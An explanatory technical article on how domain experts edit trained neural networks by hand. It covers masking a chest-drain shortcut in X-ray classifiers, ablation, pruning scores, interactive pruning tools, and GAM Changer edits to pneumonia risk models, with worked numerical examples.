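# Expert editing of trained neural networks: benefits, risks and auditing

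## What it means to edit a trained network by hand

In expert editing, someone who knows the subject, such as a radiologist, lawyer or content moderator, looks inside a trained neural network, finds a part that seems wrong, and switches it off, removes it or changes it. The expert bases the change on knowledge of the subject, whereas most automatic methods base it on a computed score.

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers show it many inputs with the right answers attached, and a training algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs mostly match. Nobody writes down what each number is for, so an editor has to work out what a part of the network does before deciding whether to keep it.

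### A classifier that responds to chest drains

For example, a network might receive a chest X-ray and output the probability of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air trapped around the outside of the lung keeps it from expanding fully. The X-ray enters as a grid of brightness values. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies some of those values by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number, its activation. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ from one X-ray to the next. Near the end, the network has reduced the image to a short list of numbers called features. The final layer weighs these features to produce one score for each possible answer.

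A unit is any part of the network that a person can switch off separately. It may be a single neuron or, in an image network, a channel, which is one learned filter and the map of activations it produces. In language models it is often an attention head, one of the parallel components that carry information from one word to another.

Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, including things a doctor would never count as evidence. For example, many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a chest drain, the tube usually used to treat the condition by letting the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how this affected a classifier. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The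 team then measured the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four out of five positive cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, who are in far less danger than untreated patients.

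Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately created the same problem by using training data in which drains and disease usually occurred together. Their standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern, but only 0.23, well below chance, on images that went against it. Rescaling the output scores separately for X-rays with and without drains brought both figures to 0.73 without changing the network. So the network had also learned real signs of disease, and Kina and Petersen attribute most of the fault to the final layers that turn features into a prediction. This makes editing by hand more practical, because the final layer is the easiest part to reach.

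The size of the problem varies by model. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, measured 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. They also inspected five images by eye and found drains in three labelled "no drain", so the true gap could be different.

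### Masks, ablation, pruning and retraining

The simplest edit uses a mask, a list of zeros and ones that someone multiplies into the weights or activations. A one leaves a part on and a zero switches it off. For the final layer the formula, which comes from Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, is:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of features for one input. W holds the final layer's weights, with a row for each class and a column for each feature. Q is the mask, which has the same shape as W, and ⊙ means multiplying the two entry by entry. b adds a constant to each class's score. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total to give probabilities, p, that add up to 1. When Q is all ones, the formula gives the original model. Setting a whole column of Q to zero stops that feature from affecting any class's score.

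Suppose the X-ray network has three features, each either 0 or 1, and these invented weights:

| Class | Lung edge away from the ribs | Lung fills the chest | Chest drain | Constant (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Not collapsed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For a patient whose lung has healed but who still has the drain in, f = (0, 1, 1). The score for "collapsed" is 4 and the score for "not collapsed" is 1 + 2 = 3, so softmax gives a 73% probability of a collapsed lung, which is a false alarm. The radiologist then sets the third column of Q to zero. The scores become 0 and 3, and the probability drops to 5%.

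Other patients fare differently:

| X-ray | f | Original model | Drain column set to zero | Masked, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healed lung, drain still in | (0, 1, 1) | 73% | 5% | 5% |
| Collapsed lung, drain in | (1, 0, 1) | 95% | 27% | 73% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | (1, 0, 0) | 27% | 27% | 73% |

The mask removes the false alarm, but it also makes a previously correct prediction wrong. It doesn't change the prediction for the untreated patient, whose drain feature was already zero. That prediction is wrong because the weight on the lung edge is too small, and training didn't need to raise it while the network could rely on the drain. The last column shows the results if retraining then raises that weight from 1 to 3 with the mask still in place.

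This is why an edit often comes with retraining, a further round of training on the changed model. Retraining can be confined to the final layer, with everything before it frozen, or cover the whole network. Retraining the whole network can repair more of the damage, but it is also more likely to rebuild a drain detector somewhere else, since drains still predict the label in the data. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, warn that the remaining parts may already carry some of the same information as the removed part, a related problem that the toy example leaves out.

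For units deeper in a network, researchers more often speak of ablation, which means replacing a unit's output to remove or measure its effect. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average output over many inputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that using the mean lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal use. The choice can change the results considerably. If 40% of the training X-rays showed a drain, mean ablation would set the third feature to 0.4 for every patient. The three patients above would then come out at 20%, 65% and 65%, all on the correct side of 50% without retraining.

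In some tests, real models are just as sensitive to the choice of replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares zeros, averages and values borrowed from another input as replacements in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Replacing the components that mattered for a prediction gave results within seven points of each other for all three. The reverse test, which kept those components and replaced everything else, preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with borrowed values. An edit record, which describes what someone changed, why, in what order and with what measured effect, ought therefore to include the replacement value.

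Ablation can be quite precise. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set 4 of the 512 units in one layer to zero. These units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and without them the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing 20 units lowered that accuracy to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. However, Bau and colleagues chose the units by measuring the damage from removing them, and a person choosing by eye might do worse.

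Removing any units reduces a network's capacity, so a drop in accuracy proves little by itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablation with removing the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same kind. A random-edit control applies this comparison to an expert's choices.

Pruning permanently removes weights or units, usually the ones an algorithm scores as least important. Its usual aim is a smaller or faster model, and networks often recover with retraining. But the scores can understate the importance of units that share a job. In the small digit classifier of *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), four units did so little that they were obvious candidates for pruning, while two others shared the job of recognising sixes. Removing both of those made the network misread a large part of the sixes, but removing either one alone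 did not.

### Spurious features and worst-group accuracy

The chest drain is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for the prediction. Text can also contain spurious features. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) describe a collection of newsgroup posts in which some punctuation marks appear more often under one topic because of how its contributors write. Classifiers use these marks as clues to the topic.

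A spurious feature does little visible harm while the test data resemble the training data. It shows up on shifted data, which come from a different source or mixture, such as an emergency ward where nobody has had a drain yet. It also shows up when someone splits the test set into groups by label and spurious feature together. For the X-rays that makes four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group does worst. Average accuracy lets the big groups drown out the small ones, as in this invented test of 1,000 X-rays:

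| Group | X-rays | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, drain | 400 | 90% | 99% |
| Collapsed, no drain | 100 | 70% | 50% |
| Healthy, drain | 100 | 75% | 60% |
| Healthy, no drain | 400 | 90% | 99% |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 70% | 50% |

Anyone who looked only at the average would choose Model B, which misses half of the untreated patients.

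Gaps of this size are common in published tests. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training gave 90.7% accuracy on average and 64.9% on the worst group. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that widening a network lowered its average error while the worst group's error rose from 25.6% to over 60%. Larger size doesn't seem to have this effect in general. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger models did not harm the worst group in any setting tested, and that larger pretrained models often helped.

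### Parts that people can name

Real neurons often lack the single clear meaning that each feature has had so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so that switching one off would disturb all of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to get around this problem. It takes the first network's activations h, rewrites them as a much longer list z in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then rebuilds h from that list. Training penalises both poor rebuilding and too many active entries. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the activations, called a sparse autoencoder feature, and many of these directions have a meaning people can name. To edit a feature, a person changes its entry, which turns z into z′, and adds only the difference to the original activations: h′ = h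 + D(z′ − z), where D holds the directions. This keeps the autoencoder's own rebuilding errors out of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) treats each feature's name as a hypothesis to test on fresh examples, including examples chosen to disprove it. Information can also be present when its feature is inactive, because a more specialised feature may have absorbed it.

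A concept bottleneck model is designed around named concepts. One part of the network scores concepts that people can understand, such as "lung edge visible" or "chest drain", and a simple final layer predicts the label from those scores alone. An expert who objects to "chest drain" can delete it from the final layer, which is the same as masking a column, except that here the columns have names. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy suffers when the list of concepts omits something relevant, and that variants that let extra information through the bottleneck recover the accuracy but are less transparent. In versions that discover their concepts from data, an expert may also find some that make no sense for the task.

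### Editing, correcting and labelling

A radiologist who sees the false alarm on the healed patient can overrule it. If the model is a concept bottleneck model, the radiologist can instead correct a concept score for that X-ray and have the final layer recompute the answer, a method introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Neither correction changes the model, so the next patient with a drain gets the same false alarm. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) calls this a local intervention and contrasts it with a global edit, which changes how the model treats every later input.

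Labelling also differs from editing. A radiologist who marks the drains in 5,000 X-rays changes nothing in the model until someone trains it on the marks, and the training algorithm then determines which weights change. In an edit, a person chooses which weights to change. An edit's wide reach makes it attractive but also dangerous, because a mistake affects every patient whose prediction the edit changes, including those whose predictions nobody had complained about.

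People who agree that the model's reliance on the drain is a fault disagree about how to fix it. Some think the expert should edit the model directly. Others think developers should instead change the data or the training, for instance by collecting more X-rays of untreated patients. In a third approach, which Enouen and Galhotra's method CBDebug follows, the expert marks the fault and retraining corrects it. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, tried a version of this in which a clinician named chest drains as the problem in ordinary language and an AI coding agent trained a new classifier to depend on them less.

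These views differ on three questions: whether people pick the right parts, whether their edits beat simpler fixes, and whether removing a part removes what it did. Direct editing needs the answer to all three to be yes. Marking the fault depends mostly on the first, since retraining is supposed to correct whatever removal leaves behind. Changing the data can work even if the answer to all three is no, though someone still has to notice the drain.

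## How manual masks are combined with automatic pruning

An expert who switches off a chest drain detector wants a better model, while an engineer who prunes usually wants a smaller one. Both produce a mask, so the two approaches can be combined. An algorithm lists parts to remove, and a subject expert adds parts to the list or takes them off. How much the expert helps depends on what the algorithm's scores measure and what they miss.

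### How an algorithm scores weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Lookahead*, explain why such a crude rule works fairly well. If W holds a layer's weights, M is the mask and x is the input, pruning changes the layer's output by at most

‖W − M ⊙ W‖ × ‖x‖

where the double bars mean squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. For a fixed number of removals, dropping the smallest weights makes the first factor as small as possible.

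This limit covers only one layer, though. A small weight can matter a great deal if the next layer multiplies its result by a large number. Park and colleagues therefore score a weight w that connects neuron j to neuron k by

score(w) = |w| × ‖weights into j‖ × ‖weights out of k‖

They call this look-ahead pruning. Like magnitude pruning, it needs only the weights and no data.

A more direct approach is to estimate how much the model's error would rise without the weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), rejected the obvious method of deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again, because it would have taken far too long. They approximated the change instead. Let E be the error on the training data, u_k the value of weight k and δu_k a small change to it. Then

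δE ≈ Σ g_k δu_k + ½ Σ h_kk δu_k² + ½ Σ h_jk δu_j δu_k

where the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here g_k is the slope of the error as weight k changes, h_kk is the curvature (how quickly that slope itself changes), and h_jk describes how two weights interact. The slopes are about zero once training has settled, so the first sum drops out. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the last sum, which amounts to assuming that deleting several weights does the same damage as deleting each one alone, added up. Deleting weight k means changing it by −u_k, so the score is

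s_k = ½ h_kk u_k²

The three rules can disagree completely, as with these invented weights:

| Weight | Size | Weights into j | Weights out of k | Curvature | Look-ahead score | Optimal Brain Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

Magnitude pruning would remove weight A, look-ahead pruning would remove B, and Optimal Brain Damage would remove C. Weight C is large, but the error hardly depends on it, perhaps because the neuron that feeds it is rarely active on the training data.

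Le Cun and colleagues tested their score on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable parameters. The predicted rise in error matched the real one for roughly the first 800 deletions. After that, the terms they had left out began to matter, including the interactions between weights. When a score ignores those interactions, two units that share a function, like the pair that recognised sixes in the digit classifier described earlier, can each look expendable. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters and keep almost the same performance. Engineers still work in much the same way. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026) recommends training the network, pruning a small percentage of the weights, retraining and repeating, and warns that there is no universal recipe.

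The choice of pruning score matters most when pruning is heavy. Park and colleagues pruned a digit classifier with an initial error rate of 1.98%. After pruning to 6.36% of the weights and retraining, the error rate was 1.67% for look-ahead pruning, 1.75% for magnitude pruning and 2.36% for random pruning. With only 0.23% of the weights left, the error rates were 6.7%, 19.9% and 88.7%. So a lightly pruned network probably has many acceptable masks, and an expert who swaps a few units may lose very little accuracy.

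Newer scores also produce different rankings. *Less is MoE* (2026) compares three of them on a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. One score used Fisher information, which is computed from the gradients of the error. The sub-networks it kept overlapped by only about 29% with those kept by each of the other two scores, which overlapped with each other by 55%. A human expert who overrules an algorithm is therefore often overruling one of several defensible rankings.

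### What the scores miss

All these scores measure how much the trained network depends on a part, not whether it should. In the toy X-ray network, the largest weight was the 4 on the chest drain, so magnitude pruning would have kept it and removed the lung weights first.

A unit that detects a rare disease has the opposite problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training X-rays show the disease, and removing the detector raises the error on each of those 10 by 3. The average increase over the whole training set is 0.003. A unit whose removal raised the error on every X-ray by 0.01 would score more than three times as high.

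Developers can correct part of this by changing the data used to calculate the scores, without picking units by hand. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes pruning a language model for biomedical use by averaging each sub-network's importance over a sample of biomedical text and removing the sub-networks with the lowest averages. A sample with plenty of rare cases should protect the rare disease detector in the same way. It wouldn't help with the chest drain unless developers also chose X-rays in which drains and disease were no longer correlated.

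### Editing the mask by hand

People have combined these scores with their own judgement from the start. Le Cun and colleagues proposed Optimal Brain Damage both as an automatic procedure and as an interactive tool. They plotted the scores of the 10,000 parameters in an earlier digit network, saw that large groups were expendable, and removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error on new digits rose by 50%, yet the network misclassified fewer of them. Altogether, the interactive work cut the parameters by a factor of four, and automatic deletion then cut them by a further factor of more than two. However, the researchers relied on the scores and used no special knowledge of handwriting.

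*ViNNPruner* (Schlegel, Schiegg and Keim, 2022) describes a tool meant to bring in that kind of knowledge. The user loads a trained network and a dataset, sets a pruning ratio for each layer, and runs either magnitude or look-ahead pruning. The tool then draws each layer's mask as a grid, with a row for each channel and a square for each kernel, the small block of weights that connects the channel to one of its inputs. Pruned weights appear in red, so a completely red row means the whole channel has been pruned. The user can also pick an image and compare the layer's feature maps before and after pruning. A feature map shows where in the image a channel responds.

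The user can then prune by hand. Brushing a rectangle over the grid removes everything inside it, and clicking a channel's feature map marks that channel for removal in the next step. Selecting a removed channel again restores it. After each step, the user can compare accuracy, loss, precision and recall with earlier steps, and look at the confusion matrix, a table of which classes the model mistakes for which. The confusion matrix is probably the most useful of these for a domain expert, since pruning can badly reduce performance on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. The tool keeps every step on screen, so the user can go back if an edit turns out badly.

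The evidence for ViNNPruner comes from use cases, with no controlled user study. In one layer of VGG, a large image classifier, magnitude pruning spread its removals fairly evenly, while look-ahead pruning seemed to remove whole channels. Schlegel and colleagues also removed whole feature maps from AlexNet, an older image classifier, which they used on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Accuracy did not change significantly. The removed maps seemed to carry little information, so a good automatic score might have chosen them as well. Neither case involved a spurious feature or a rare class, where an expert should help most.

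### Why the order matters

Suppose a layer has six units with scores of 9, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm removes two of them. The expert wants to remove the unit scoring 9, which is spurious, and to protect the unit scoring 1, which detects a rare disease.

| Procedure | Scores of removed units | Scores of remaining units |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 2, 1 | 9, 7, 5, 3 |
| Algorithm first, then expert | 9, 2 | 7, 5, 3, 1 |
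| Expert first, then algorithm | 9, 3, 2 | 7, 5, 1 |

When the algorithm runs first, it removes units 2 and 1, and the expert then restores unit 1 and removes unit 9. When the expert goes first, they remove unit 9 and protect unit 1, so the algorithm removes units 2 and 3. The order therefore changes the final model even though the expert's opinions and the algorithm's scores are the same. Unit 3 survives when the algorithm runs first only because the algorithm used one of its two removals on unit 1, which the expert then restored.

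The two models also differ in size, which makes it hard to compare their accuracy fairly. The algorithm can correct this by removing the next-lowest unit whenever the expert restores one. In this example, both orders would then remove units 9, 3 and 2. This requires the tool to store the expert's protections separately. Multiplying the two masks can't protect anything, because the algorithm's zero for unit 1 stays zero whatever the expert's mask contains.

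The result can also depend on which units the pruning ratio applies to. A third of all six units is two. But if the expert goes first and the tool applies the ratio only to the four units still open to pruning, a third is 1.33. If the tool rounds down, it removes only unit 2, which gives the same model as running the algorithm first.

The example also keeps the scores fixed, but in a real network, removing a unit changes the look-ahead scores in the neighbouring layers, and retraining changes all the scores. Park and colleagues found that order matters even when pruning is fully automatic. With 0.23% of the weights left in their digit classifier, pruning from the input layer towards the output gave an error of 6.6%, and pruning in the opposite direction gave 5.6%.

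Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev saw this freedom as an advantage in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data through Pruning*. They wanted users to choose the order of removal themselves, based on what they knew about the problem, and to retrain the network after removing each element. In one application, a network predicted the winner of US presidential elections from 12 yes-or-no questions, and pruning reduced these to five. Four of the five were the same in every run, but the fifth varied when the researchers changed the network, the pruning strategy or the starting weights. An expert reading the pruned network as an explanation of elections would have had good reason to trust only the four questions that stayed the same.

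Editing the mask before the algorithm runs suits an expert who already knows which units to protect. But in a network with thousands of units, the expert may need the algorithm to narrow down what to look at, and it could then remove a unit that detects a rare disease before anyone has worked out what that unit does. ViNNPruner allows manual and automatic steps in either order. A user can protect an entire layer by leaving its pruning ratio at zero, but for a single channel Schlegel and colleagues describe only restoring it after pruning.

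### Combined against automatic pruning

The most useful measurements come from *CNNPruner* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an older tool for convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier. CNNPruner has a manual mode, and users can double-click a filter (the learned pattern behind a channel) to add it to the pruning plan or remove it. ViNNPruner's developers wrongly describe CNNPruner as having no manual pruning. The main differences are that ViNNPruner handles more types of network, while CNNPruner retrains the model as part of every pruning step.

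CNNPruner gives each filter two scores. Sensitivity estimates how much the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, would change if the filter's output were zero:

sensitivity = |∂L/∂f × f|

Here L is the loss and f is the filter's output, and the tool rescales the results to make filters comparable. Instability is the average distance between a filter's rank and its mean rank across five sensitivity calculations. Unimportant filters tend to change rank the most, so Li and colleagues treat high instability as another reason to remove a filter. The user drags a threshold along the sensitivity scale and sees the estimated effect before pruning anything.

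In one case study, Li and colleagues shrank a classifier of cats and dogs from 2,200 filters to 182, and its accuracy fell only from 92.76% to 92.64%. A person chose how many filters to remove at each step, and the scores determined which ones. Retraining took 91 epochs, or passes through the training data, compared with 110 for an automatic schedule that removed half the filters each time and made finer adjustments at the end. Choosing the number of filters by hand therefore saved computing time, but halving is a coarse schedule for comparison. Li and colleagues accept that automatic pruning in steps of 1% would give a better model, though it would take more computation.

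In Li and colleagues' other comparison, which is closer to an expert edit, a classifier of six kinds of scene had become much worse at recognising buildings during pruning. They examined photographs of buildings that the pruned model now got wrong, and saw that the automatic plan had removed two filters that responded clearly to buildings and kept two that responded noisily. They refined the plan to keep the clear pair and remove the noisy pair, then ran each plan ten times. Average accuracy on buildings rose from 81.46% with the automatic plan to 86.17% with the refined one, and overall accuracy rose from 85.18% to 85.30%.

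Their counts of images that pruning fixed or broke show where the improvement came from:

| Net change in correct test images after pruning | Automatic plan | Refined plan |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | −23.0 | −2.4 |
| Other five classes together | +14.4 | −2.5 |
| All classes | −8.6 | −4.9 |

With the swap, the model classified about 21 more photographs of buildings correctly per run, but about 17 fewer from the other classes. Restoring one of the filters may have caused some of those losses, since Li and colleagues credit the removal of a Filter 5, apparently the same one, with helping the model recognise mountains. The swap is worthwhile if buildings matter more than mountains, which no automatic score could have determined. But Li and colleagues chose the swap by looking at test images and then measured its success on the same test set, which favours the refined plan. They also didn't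 compare it with random swaps of two filters. The only outsiders who tried the tool were two researchers in network acceleration, who liked it but provided only interview feedback.

Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Compress and Compare*, report a much larger recovery. They started with T5-Large, a language model with 775 million parameters that had an F1 score of 90.5% on answering questions about a passage. F1 measures how well the words of each answer match the correct one. Removing the smallest 10% of the weights cut the score to 4%, and the model began repeating words from the passage. Boggust and colleagues sorted the layers by how much pruning had changed them and found that normalisation layers had changed most. These layers keep activations within a steady range and contain few weights. Restoring them returned the score to its original level, even with 30% pruning.

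That is strong evidence that a person can catch a mistake in an automatic mask. However, the person used knowledge about neural networks, which a developer could turn into a rule that spares normalisation layers in every future model. A radiologist's objection to one unit in one network is harder to automate. Boggust and colleagues also had eight model compression specialists try their tool, but they studied how the specialists worked and didn't compare the resulting models with automatically pruned ones. They consider ViNNPruner's interactive approach hard to scale to large models, which seems right for a model the size of T5-Large.

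No controlled comparison of combined and purely automatic pruning seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Some recent work uses software in place of the person. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, had one language model prune another. At each step, the first model received sensitivity scores for every layer and the results of its previous choices, then set how much to prune from each layer. The system used an automatic score to choose the individual weights. It undid any step that raised the pruned model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by more than 15%.

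After the new system removed about 43% of its weights, an eight-billion-parameter model answered 56.67% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The unpruned model scored 77.38%, and the best of the comparison methods scored 36.29%. But the comparison methods removed a fixed number of weights from every small block, based on magnitude alone. The new system had a better way to score individual weights and more freedom in where to remove them, so its advantage may have little to do with the reviewer. A fairer test would compare the reviewer with a simple formula given the same layer scores.

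Other automatic methods have moved closer to measuring the damage directly. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a method that temporarily switches neurons off, records the change in loss, and uses more of its limited trials on uncertain cases. Le Cun and colleagues found this test too slow in 1990. It removes some of the errors that a human reviewer might otherwise have caught, but it still can't distinguish a useful neuron from a spurious one that happens to lower the loss.

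Research on interactive tools has mostly addressed other tasks. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, reviewed 184 papers from the main visualisation conference between 2016 and 2025. Where people used such tools to steer a model's development, they most often adjusted training settings, followed by features, the choice of samples and the data itself. Newer tools may make it easier to find the right part to edit. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool that lets a user describe a concept in ordinary language, find sparse autoencoder features that seem to match it, and type in new sentences to see whether a feature responds. A radiologist could check a suspected "chest drain" feature in a report-reading model this way before adding it to a mask.

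## The case for letting domain experts edit models directly

The case for direct editing rests mainly on the fact that some faults can't be seen in the data, which is the source of both pruning scores and test results. Records describe what happened to people under the decisions made at the time, so a model can match them closely and still give dangerous advice when it is used to help make new decisions. Someone who knows how the records came about may be the only person able to notice.

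### What hospital records leave out

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One system, which learned simple rules from patient records, found that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the pattern to send asthma patients home would have denied them the care that kept their death rate low.

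Some invented numbers make the problem clearer:

| Pneumonia patients | Deaths with the usual care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 8% | 20% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 12% |

If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records show the 8% risk with that care but not the 20% risk without it. More records from the same hospitals would only make the 8% estimate more precise. A doctor who knows where those patients went can tell that the model's estimate is too low for this decision, though perhaps not by how much.

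The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still considered them too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem by retraining, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The worry was reasonable, because when Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on pneumonia data, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk.

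Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found similar patterns in newer intensive care records. High blood sodium is dangerous, yet patients above 155 units (mEq/L) died less often than patients at 145, after adjustment for other risk factors. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards. Any accurate model of these data would predict a lower risk of death for the severe cases than for the moderate ones. Researchers could check whether treatment explained the pattern because the hospital had recorded the treatments, but an expert's knowledge matters most when the records omit them.

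### One curve for each input

Caruana and colleagues could find and fix the asthma pattern because they used a generalized additive model. This kind of model turns each input into a number and adds the numbers up:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here p is the predicted probability, and the left-hand side is its log odds. Each x is an input, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that gives the contribution of each value of that input. The constant β₀ sets the baseline.

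Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of dying. A patient in their nineties gets +0.5 for age and −0.2 for asthma, and everything else contributes zero. The total is −1.9, a risk of 13.0%. If an expert changes the asthma contribution to zero, the total becomes −1.7 and the risk 15.4%. The expert knows before running any test that the edit adds 0.2 to the score of every patient with asthma and changes nobody else's prediction.

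Caruana and colleagues also shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. An editor can then delete a whole curve without biasing the predictions up or down. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer together, so an editor who wants to remove an input has to check whether it appears in those terms too.

The curves depend on each other during training, because the model can spread a pattern's effect across related inputs. Caruana (2022) therefore advises developers to leave suspect inputs in the model while it trains and edit their curves afterwards. If developers left asthma out from the start, an input such as wheezing could pick up part of its effect, where nobody would think to look for it.

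The pneumonia and sepsis models learned their curves with boosted trees, not deep neural networks. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. But the curves can also be small neural networks. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input its own network, trained all the networks together, and got accuracy similar to that of other additive models. Training takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs or when the model uses pairs of inputs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) addresses this by selecting inputs during training.

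The argument about missing knowledge applies to any model trained on records, including a deep network, but the effects of an edit are less certain in a deep network. The final layer of the toy X-ray network is also a sum, so masking its drain column is much like deleting a curve. However, all the features in that sum come from the same image through shared layers, so another feature may still carry information about the drain. Deeper in the network, one unit can affect many others. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *Interpretability, Then What?*, where they expect the neuron edits in earlier work to have unknown effects. Anyone who edits a deep network for the same reasons, as users of the language-model method SHIFT do, therefore needs separate evidence that the edit did what they intended.

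### The editing tools in GAM Changer

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit additive models without writing code. It draws each curve as a row of steps, one for each range of values. The user selects part of the curve and picks a tool. This invented example has four steps, with 100, 100, 300 and 100 patients:

| Tool | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
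| Original scores | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Interpolate (straight line between the ends) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Make increasing | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Align to the left | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "make increasing" tool adjusts the scores so that they never fall from one step to the next, while minimizing Σ n(s′ − s)², where n is the number of patients in a step, s the old score and s′ the new one. This changes the curve as little as possible, especially where there are many patients. In the example, steps 2 and 3 both get a score of 0.35, which is closer to the old score of the step with more patients.

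After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a group such as women. It also lists the inputs on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else, and keeps a history of edits so the user can undo them.

### Editing the pneumonia model

Wang and colleagues used the tool on a pneumonia model trained on data from the same 14,199 patients that Caruana and colleagues had studied. A machine learning researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician and two other researchers, all from the same team. *GAM Changer*, the team's earlier paper (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), reports that they deleted the effect of asthma, raising its score from −0.2 to 0, so that patients with asthma counted as average. The team called this a conservative edit, since these patients' true risk without intensive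 care could be well above average.

The team also changed the age curve. The predicted risk rose with age but dropped suddenly after 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. The team raised it to match patients just under 100. The edit affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000. Accuracy on the sample fell by 0.0004 because the model now wrongly predicted death for two of the 28 who had survived. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, because women tend to live longer.

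This edit has weaker support than the asthma edit. Nobody had found a hidden treatment that protected people over 100. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop in predicted risk was probably due to chance, because the data included so few patients that old, though they also suggested that people who live so long may be unusually resilient. A doctor can help choose between these explanations, but a rule that stops predicted risk from falling in old age would have produced much the same edit.

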